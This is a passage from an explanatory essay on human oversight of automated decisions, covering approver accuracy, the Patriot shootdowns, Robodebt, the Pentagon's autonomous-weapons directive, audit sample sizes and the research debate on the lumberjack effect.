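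One better way to find out what approvers do is to insert cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong. Airports do something comparable with Threat Image Projection, which EDPS explains adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether she caught them. If the benefits office plants 100 wrong recommendations and the caseworkers stop 50, *c* is probably between 40% and 60%. Reviewing the planted cases at 7.2 minutes each takes 12 hours, or 1% of the team's time.

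Measuring *f* takes many more cases because it has to be so low. If caseworkers overturn 2 of 100 recommendations that are known to be right, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, so the office could not tell whether it was above or below the limit of 1.02%. If they overturn 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 1.2% to 3.1%, which is enough to show that the review does more harm than good. Re-examining the actual overrides usually takes less work.

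The other method is a second, independent decision. The EDPS distinguishes two ways of applying the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, a second person checks what the first one decided, and in the parallel version both decide without knowing the other's answer. The parallel version is much more informative for measurement. If the second caseworker sees neither the recommendation nor her colleague's decision and regularly arrives at a different answer from both, the colleague's agreement with the system is weak evidence that either is right. When she disagrees, someone still has to find out which answer is wrong.

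### Blame without control

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, requiring human oversight makes a bad system look safe to adopt. An agency can answer any doubt about the algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, when it would otherwise have to show that the algorithm was good enough.

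Green finds this reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required a written warning and relied on the judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a decision, and if it does change decisions, it has the effect the court worried about.

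The same move lets an agency promote a system while denying responsibility for it. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the general habit by analogy with greenwashing. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without evidence that the human has any effect. They suggest asking what the person's presence is supposed to change and whether anyone has tested it.

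When something goes wrong, the obvious person to blame is the one who was supposed to make the system safe. Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy", said facial recognition had not failed, and noted that the detective and commanding officer had been disciplined.

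The chief had a point, since a match is only a lead and the detective should have investigated further. But he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If a detective reviewed 100 matches, recognised 90% of the 96 false ones and never rejected a true one, about ten false matches and four true ones would remain, so roughly 70% of the people she went on to pursue would be innocent. Hardly any reviewer could make that system safe, and the detective had not chosen to buy it. Green therefore holds the chief and the suppliers mainly responsible.

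Ben Wagner's 2019 article *Liable, but Not in Control?* examines people who are legally responsible for decisions that an automated system has in effect already made. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

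In the benefits office, the supplier and the managers who bought the system determine how often its recommendations are wrong. Managers decide how many claims each caseworker has to approve and whether an override counts against her. The designers decide whether the employer's letter appears on the screen. The caseworker controls how carefully she reads in the time she has. It would be reasonable to blame her for ignoring a letter that was on the screen, but not for failing to find one when she had only 43 seconds to look.

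Bellenguez and colleagues add that splitting responsibility can leave nobody responsible for some problems. The analyst expects the decision-maker to deal with unusual cases, while the decision-maker assumes the analyst has allowed for them. A claim with late holiday pay can easily be missed this way.

However, people tend to check more carefully when they have to answer for their decisions, so removing all blame from approvers would tend to make them less careful. The EDPS advises looking for the causes of a failure in the whole system, including the number of alerts and the procedures operators had to follow, before judging the operator. An office that follows this advice can still hold a caseworker responsible for the part she could control.

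Green's first claim is too broad if it means that human review never helps. He cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, which increases detention, and that these decisions are harsher for Black defendants. But he also acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County caught many of their system's errors. Both results fit the formula, since the effect of review depends on how good the system is and what the reviewers know. His practical proposal doesn't depend on the broad claim. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it. Since *c* and *f* depend on workload, the agency would have to collect this evidence under normal working conditions and repeat the test when the workload or the software changes.

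### Do the remedies work?

Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and experiments have found that this can help. This changes an approver's task drastically, because she has to decide what to do with the claim instead of only looking for a reason to stop a refusal. Recommendation approval then becomes a choice with advice again. Since the office has time for only about 1,000 full assessments a month, it could reserve this method for a random sample, which would also give a rough idea of how often the system is wrong.

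Requiring a written reason only for overrides, as Poland does, mainly makes agreement more attractive. It may prevent some careless overrides, but it also prevents good ones. Requiring a reason for every decision removes this imbalance. But at one minute each, 10,000 reasons take 167 hours, about 14% of the team's time, and caseworkers would soon have a standard sentence to paste in. A more specific question might work better. For example, the system could hold a letter until the caseworker has entered what the claimant's attachment says, which she can't do without opening it.

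Some agencies also require a supervisor's approval for each override. This sounds like another obstacle, but the arithmetic is surprisingly favourable. Take the system that is wrong in 2% of cases and give both people the same rates as before, a *c* of 50% and an *f* of 2%. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

| Who can overturn a recommendation | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Final error |
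|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 2.00% |
| One caseworker | 50% | 2% | 2.96% |
| Either of two people | 75% | 3.96% | 4.38% |
| Two people who must agree | 25% | 0.04% | 1.54% |

Requiring two people to agree before changing a recommendation makes review useful instead of harmful, because two people rarely overturn the same correct recommendation by mistake. It also adds little work, since the supervisor looks at only the 296 claims that the caseworker wants to change. But the benefit depends on the supervisor forming her own view of the file and the caseworker continuing to raise doubts, even though each one creates work for her boss. Both conditions are hard to meet. Where managers discouraged or forbade overrides, as some did in Poland, requiring a second signature would probably have left almost no corrections. The rule also makes it harder to correct a wrongful refusal, so an office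 that cares most about those errors might let one caseworker overturn a recommended refusal but require two people to overturn a recommended payment.

A time floor keeps the approve button inactive for a set period. It is easy to build but also easy to evade, because the caseworker can answer emails while the file is open. It can still be useful because it forces managers to account for the time that approvals take. With a floor of two minutes, 1,200 hours allow at most 36,000 approvals. An office with 100,000 claims would have to hire more people, let claims wait, or admit that it decides most of them automatically.

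Training has a similar limit. According to EDPS, people rely on a system less blindly if they have seen it fail during training, and Green says training reduces automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Planted test cases let caseworkers keep seeing errors on the job. They make errors more frequent, which gives caseworkers a reason to keep looking, and they provide feedback that ordinary claims rarely do. The office has to keep test letters from reaching real people and prevent staff from recognising the tests. It also has to invent the errors, so it will mostly plant mistakes that its designers already know about. It would include late holiday pay only if someone had already noticed that the system gets it wrong.

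## What do people do when no one approves each case?

Under supervised automation, the system sends out the refusal of the claim with the late holiday pay overnight, without a caseworker having read the file. People still shape the result, but through decisions about the whole process that apply to thousands of claims at once.

Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale, called this kind of work supervisory control and divided it into five roles. The supervisor plans what the system should achieve, teaches it through instructions and settings, monitors what it does, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the results before planning again. A manager in the benefits office might plan to shorten waiting times, tell the developers how the system should treat late payments, watch the daily number of refusals, halt the system after a day with an unusual number, and change the rule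 on late payments.

A single operator of an undersea vehicle may fill all five of Sheridan's roles in an afternoon. In an office, different people fill them, sometimes years apart, and Sheridan's list doesn't cover who may put the system to use. The work is therefore easier to follow as three tasks: design (which covers planning and teaching), authorisation, and monitoring (which includes intervening). AlgorithmWatch also recommends looking beyond the technology to the decision to use a system at all, and asking whether an agency is automating because it can't afford staff.

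### Design: who bears the errors

The designers first choose an objective. A program trained to predict which claims caseworkers refused in the past will copy their mistakes. If the designers train it only on refusals that survived an appeal, the refusals it learns from will be more reliable, but most will involve people who knew how to appeal. The designers also choose what data the program uses, including whether it can read an attached letter.

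When no one approves each case, people set the threshold the system uses to decide. Suppose the system refuses every claim that scores above the threshold and pays the rest. The last two rows use the same figures as the filter described earlier, but no caseworker reviews the flagged claims.

| Refuse above | Ineligible claims refused | Eligible claims refused | Ineligible claims paid | Total errors |
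|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 80 | 400 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| 70 | 450 | 1,550 | 50 | 1,600 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 prevents 200 wrongful payments but causes 500 wrongful refusals. This makes sense only to someone who considers a wrongful payment at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. To justify lowering it further to 70, that ratio would have to be at least 19. Testing the software cannot determine what the ratio should be. Wrongful payments fall on the public budget, while wrongful refusals fall on people who may have no money for rent, so choosing between them is a policy decision even if a technician makes it by changing a setting.

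Whoever sets the threshold decides the claim of the woman with the late holiday pay without knowing about it. Her score is 87, so the office pays her if the threshold is 90 and refuses her if it is 80.

Designers can also exclude some cases from automation. A rule that sends every claim with an attachment to a caseworker would protect this claimant at any threshold. However, if 1,500 claims a month have attachments and each takes 20 minutes to review, the rule uses 500 of the team's 1,200 hours.

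### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects flying objects, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered many missiles worldwide. The Tornado also failed to identify itself electronically as friendly, probably because of a fault on board. The battery lacked its usual communication links, so its crew had little information from other units. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They had about a minute to decide,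 and they fired.

In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The task force noted that the batteries had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen. For example, if each observation has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal misclassification, the chance of at least one in two million observations is about 86%.

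Both inquiries found several causes, but most of them were in the design. Broad criteria work like a low threshold in the benefits office, catching more real missiles but also more friendly planes. The right setting depends on how many of each are in the sky, and the designers had prepared for a different mix. Authorisation also failed to some extent, because a battery without its links was not the system that had been planned. Monitoring could hardly have made up for this. A person formally decided whether to fire on the Tornado, but a minute is not much time to find out that a classification is wrong. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

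### Authorisation: who may switch it on

An authorisation specifies who may use a system, on which cases and until when. The director of the benefits office might allow the system to decide claims from people with one employer, for six months, with a threshold no lower than 90. A claim from a self-employed person would then go to a caseworker. After six months the system would stop deciding claims unless the director renewed her permission, even if nobody had noticed a problem.

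Authorisation is also the last chance to reject a bad design before it affects anyone. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed mainly at this stage. It checked the income that welfare recipients reported every fortnight against tax data that often covered a whole year, so the system spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Her annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the system records 1,000 dollars of unreported income for every fortnight in which she received benefits. She owes the government money unless she can prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

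Much the same error occurs in the claim with the late holiday pay, where real income counts towards the wrong period. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not comply with social security law, but the 2015 cabinet proposal stated that no change in the law was necessary.

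Averaging was a design fault, and officials knew about it in time to stop it. Someone with the power to refuse permission needed to see the legal advice and act on it. Monitoring also failed. In 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averages alone could not establish a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The government did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019. The next year it announced that it would repay about 470,000 debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars.

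### Directive 3000.09

Some of the most detailed written rules on authorisation concern weapons. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further input once someone has activated it.

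With a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, an operator has to select the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is not specific enough, because it is a rule that leaves the machine to find the tanks, just as setting a threshold leaves it to decide each claim.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon goes into use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official, and all three must agree again. They have to verify, among other things, that:

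- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, or else breaks off or asks an operator for more input
- testing has covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to defeat the system
- trained operators can understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off
- lawyers have completed a legal review
- a monitoring regime will detect changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the weapon

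An approval does not expire, but it covers only what the officials reviewed. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review at both points. The rule is sensible for software. Under it, a benefits office would need new permission to extend its system from employees to the self-employed, even if the program stayed the same.

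The senior review does not apply, however, to a supervised system that defends a base or a crewed vehicle against urgent or massed attacks, provided that it targets equipment rather than people. An air-defence battery that intercepts incoming missiles could qualify, and this is close to what the Patriots were doing in 2003. Such a weapon still needs testing and a legal review, but not the approval of the three senior officials. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons officials have reviewed, so outsiders have little basis for judging how strictly they apply these rules.

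The directive's 2023 duties may also be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a new text. A letter published by Senator Gallego's office asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops by mistake, the question raised by the Patriot shootdowns.

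Officials often describe the policy inaccurately. One official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text contains no such requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no approval for a particular attack. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon. Activating it is a human decision that authorises its use, but it differs from approving a target.

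The difference is becoming more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. In response to the report, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true for now, since the doctrine's passage concerns future systems.

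### Monitoring: what to watch and when to stop

A monitoring plan has to specify what people watch, who can stop the system, and when they should stop it, but teams can easily postpone these decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. But developers have to build in the logs and the stop button, so a team that waits until deployment to plan monitoring may have neither.

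A trigger replaces a vague duty to be alert with a specific rule. Suppose the benefits office's system normally refuses an average of 25 claims a day and halts automatically if it reaches 40. If refusals vary at random, a false alarm happens about once a year. Now a scanner breaks, and the system wrongly refuses five more people a day. The daily average rises to 30, but the count reaches 40 on only about one day in 20, so the fault would typically last a month and affect around 100 people before the system stopped. A lower trigger would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms. Counting something more closely tied to the fault, such as claims without attachments, would work better. The office could also monitor successful appeals, the kind of signal that the Australian department received in 2017 and did not act on.

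With a timed veto, such as the 24 hours to block a refusal described earlier, people can still stop individual cases. On a quiet day, this may give the same result as requiring approval. If one caseworker has eight hours to review refusals and needs 20 minutes for each, she can read 24, nearly all of the usual 25. But if a faulty update produces 100 refusals in one night, she still reads only 24, and the other 76 go out unread. If each refusal had needed her approval, those 76 would have waited, and she would probably have noticed the pattern by the second day.

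A timed veto protects people least when the system fails on a large scale. The office can correct this by pausing the veto deadline whenever the queue exceeds what staff can read, so that each refusal needs approval until the backlog clears. It should also record which refusals somebody opened. Otherwise, a refusal that a caseworker read and accepted looks the same in the log as one that nobody saw.

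### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why monitoring is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls ran the process and an operator was supposed to step in when something went wrong. Designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and tried to remove her from the process. But they left her the tasks they could not work out how to automate, so she had an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs and little support.

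The first problem is that operators lose practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. These skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has watched an automatic system for a long time may be inexperienced again when she has to take over. She also takes over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

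Knowledge has the same weakness, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, and that the next generation could not be expected to have the same skills. In the benefits office, a caseworker who used to handle 1,000 claims a month might have seen five with late holiday pay. A new colleague who reviews only the claims the system passes on may never have seen one, so she would have no reason to suspect that a refusal over 1,400 euros was wrong.

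A person who takes over also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. The benefits office has an advantage over a chemical plant because it can usually stop the system and leave the claims where they are, whereas pilots cannot stop an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic, and that if nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

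Attention is another limit. Citing Norman Mackworth's research, Bainbridge states that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as time went on. Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" is rather strong for a decline in performance, but having someone watch a screen of correct decisions for eight hours is clearly a poor safeguard. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

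Her most fundamental point applies even to a perfectly attentive supervisor. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than people do, then asks a person to check them. If the computer weighs more factors than the supervisor can, the supervisor can't verify each decision as the computer makes it, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable overall. This is a serious objection to live monitoring but has less force against checking afterwards. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on a file can find an employer's letter that the system overlooked when it processed the file in a fraction of a second.

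Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. A good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so the system should raise an alarm when it is compensating unusually hard.

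In the benefits office, each caseworker could decide a few dozen ordinary claims a month from the raw file. This takes time, mostly on claims the system would have decided correctly, and managers will be tempted to cut this work when the system does well. But Bainbridge argues that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. This seems to count against planting wrong recommendations, but the immediate feedback that airport screeners get avoids most of the problem, because a screener who knows that the threat was a test has no reason to think worse of the machine. Bainbridge's paper is an argument with scattered evidence, and she did not measure how large these effects are. (Later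 experiments did, and the next section covers them.)

### How many cases to audit

Since nobody can watch every decision, the office has to check a sample. Suppose 1% of the system's decisions are wrong. A random decision is right with a probability of 0.99, so the chance that all *n* decisions in a sample are right is 0.99 to the power of *n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the office needs:

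1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 299. At 20 minutes each, the checks take about 100 hours, or 8% of the team's time. The number grows quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the sample needs to be about 3 divided by the error rate. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A fixed percentage, such as the 10% that EDPS's checklist gives as an example, is therefore a poor guide on its own. For 10,000 decisions, 10% is 1,000 cases, far more than the 299 needed if 1% of decisions are wrong. For an office with 500 decisions a month, 10% is only 50 cases, and the chance of finding an error at that same error rate drops to about 39%.

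The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs 373 cases. She should also form her own view before seeing the system's decision, for the same reasons as anyone who receives advice.

If a sample of 299 decisions contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but with 10,000 decisions a month, that could still mean errors affecting up to 100 people a month. Finding one error in the sample proves that errors happen but gives only a rough idea of how many there are.

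The office can learn more by choosing which decisions to sample from. Suppose the improved system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 50 of them are refusals of people with late holiday pay. A random sample of 299 decisions would contain one or two of these cases on average, and about 22% of the time it would contain none. But if the system refuses 500 claims in total, one refusal in ten has this error. A random sample of 29 refusals then has a 95% chance of including at least one, and checking them takes less than ten hours. Since this sample contains only refusals, the office needs a separate one to find wrongful payments.

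## Does more automation make people worse at handling failures?

Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch a process become worse at handling its failures. Later researchers tested this by comparing designs with more and less automation. Their results support it, with some gaps, for fairly simple laboratory tasks done mostly by students. Researchers still disagree about whether it holds for experienced staff doing complex work.

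### The lumberjack effect

Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree, which helps while it stands and hurts when it falls. The higher the tree, the harder the fall, so researchers call the hypothesis the lumberjack effect. It makes four predictions about what happens as the degree of automation rises:

- routine performance improves
- workload falls
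- situation awareness falls
- performance after a failure of the automation gets worse

The third prediction is supposed to explain the fourth. Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of the state of the process and the system running it. A pilot who flies by hand knows her altitude because she is constantly correcting it. If an autopilot has been controlling the altitude for an hour and suddenly disconnects, she first has to find out what it is.

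### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the share of correct decisions, and few reported how large their effects were. The team therefore ranked the designs within each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by results. They gave the same rank to designs whose results did not differ significantly.

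Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of designs and checks whether the more automated one also has the higher result. If there are no ties:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Three designs make three pairs. τ is 1 if the result rises with each step of automation and −1 if it falls with each step. If the result rises with automation in two pairs and falls in the third, τ is 0.333. Ties require a correction to the formula. If the most automated design has a higher result than the other two, and those two are tied, the corrected τ is 0.816.

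The team then averaged the values across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

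All four averages have the predicted sign, but only the one for routine performance is convincing by itself. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of 16 experiments. Performance after a return to manual control got worse in five of nine. Workload fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment. The evidence on workload is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the published test statistic (*t* = −1.284 with 12 experiments) corresponds to a *p* of about .11, not .056. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

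These values measure how consistent the direction of the effects is, but not their size. τ could be the same whether the more automated group took two extra seconds to regain control or crashed the plane. The method can also hide real effects, because it counts a small experiment that fails to detect a difference as a tie.

The trade-off is better established than the idea that loss of situation awareness explains it. Some experiments measured awareness by stopping the simulation and asking people what was going on. For others, the team counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. This is partly circular, because lost awareness is supposed to cause those errors. In one experiment, return-to-manual performance fell with every increase in the degree of automation (τ = −1), but situation awareness did not differ. People may also do worse after a failure because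 they are out of practice.

### The boundary between analysis and action

The team then looked for conditions that make the trade-off stronger. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks they had at once and the type of display made no clear difference. The strength of the trade-off did seem to depend on whether the automation only helped people assess the situation or also helped them select an action.

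In the six experiments that compared designs on both sides of this boundary, the average τ was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a return to manual control. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a system does some or all of the choosing for them. They suggested that choosing actions helps people keep track of the process, much as people remember words better when they produce them themselves. In the benefits office, the boundary lies between pre-processing and option selection.

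The value of −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, which had values of −.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Even if both were done well, two experiments from one group are a thin basis for a general rule. The general finding about failures also depends heavily on these two. Without them, the average τ for return to manual control shrinks from −.337 to about −.17 across the remaining seven experiments, and is not significantly different from zero.

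The boundary is more likely to be a chance finding because the team looked for it after seeing the data and trying several other explanations. Comparing systems across the boundary could also make a steady decline in performance with increasing automation look like a sudden drop, because systems that help select actions usually automate the earlier stages too and so have more automation overall.

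Endsley and Esin Kiris suggested in 1995 that intermediate levels of automation offered the best compromise. Onnasch and her colleagues later found no level that brought benefits without risk, and recommended that people who may have to take over keep at least some part in selecting and carrying out actions. This is a reasonable precaution, even if the boundary between automating analysis and automating the choice of action turns out to be less sharp than it seemed.

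### Few of the participants were experts

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study how operators work with automation in nuclear power plants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They accept the predictions for simple work but see little support for them in complex work. The results of the four experiments were as follows:

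| Participants | Routine performance (τ) | Return to manual control (τ) | Situation awareness (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 1 | No value | No value |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic scenarios | 0 | No value | 0 |
| Military personnel, task outside their expertise | −.816 | No value | 0 |

This is little evidence for or against the lumberjack effect. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers has a value for return to manual control, and that value is zero because the method recorded a tie. The 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, which is the predicted direction, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = .14). The experiment with military personnel working outside their expertise had only six participants.

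### The nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions on experts, using data from licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews worked through operating procedures once by hand and three times with increasing help from a computerised procedure system.

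Each scenario started with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. The researchers then introduced a new disturbance, such as a leak elsewhere, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events forced the crew to deal with the stuck valve again while other problems were building up.

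More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections. The most fundamental is that the plant failed while the support system kept working. A working support system may well improve how people handle a fault. To test the hypothesis, the procedure system would have had to become unavailable or suggest wrong steps.

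Jamieson and Skraaning later explained that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crews therefore did have to carry on without it. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, accepted that this kind of failure is common in real life. The experiment shows that these crews could cope when the automation visibly stopped. It leaves out the important case of misleading automation, so it does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong instruction.

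The objection to how the study measured situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness has been fully validated for process control, and that the operators had dealt with the valve throughout the scenario. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the ratings measured whether operators knew the valve's position. The improvement in measured awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

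Eight crews are also a small sample. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two designs only if the average difference was a little more than one standard deviation of that difference across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios. They reported a statistical power of 94% for this larger analysis and again found no effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70). A large effect in this simulator is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

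The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. This gap is less serious than it sounds because the experiment did measure how operators handled failures, which is the worrying half of the hypothesis. Operators also reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues count this in favour of the hypothesis, but Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. The ratings can't settle the question without a matching change in performance.

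In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical that more automation makes people worse at handling failures in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had called the question open, which seems a better conclusion to draw from one experiment with a debatable failure and a weak measure of awareness.

### What counts as a failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Most experiments switch the automation off or make it give a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In real accidents, the automation often works as designed but receives false data from a sensor, or runs in conditions its designers did not foresee. It may also enter a mode that the operators don't know about. In the benefits office, a server crash would be the kind of failure most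 experiments use, and a program that correctly processes a file with a missing attachment would be closer to what happens in real accidents.

Fifteen commentaries followed, and none defended the usual choice of failures in experiments. Participants typically see a fixed number of random failures, so they can learn only how often the system fails. Shayne Loft admitted that his own experiments had this weakness. He had observed that operators in aviation and defence learn which situations the automation handles badly and prepare to step in. He also noted that people often miss the first failure but get better at detecting later ones. Experiments with several failures in one session may therefore overestimate how well people would detect failures in a system that fails once a year.

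Research on drivers has a similar gap. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 automation failures from driving studies into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. In 82 of them the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two studies used failures of the wider system, such as false sensor data. Many of the studies had drivers take over in similar situations. Unlike pilots and reactor operators, most drivers have had no training with the automation, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

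Endsley used real accidents to defend the lumberjack effect. In a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents related to automation, she classed 58% as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This shows that experienced professionals can have these problems outside a laboratory, but not that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list includes only flights that went wrong. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many flights used each degree of automation and how often crews handled a failure without an accident.

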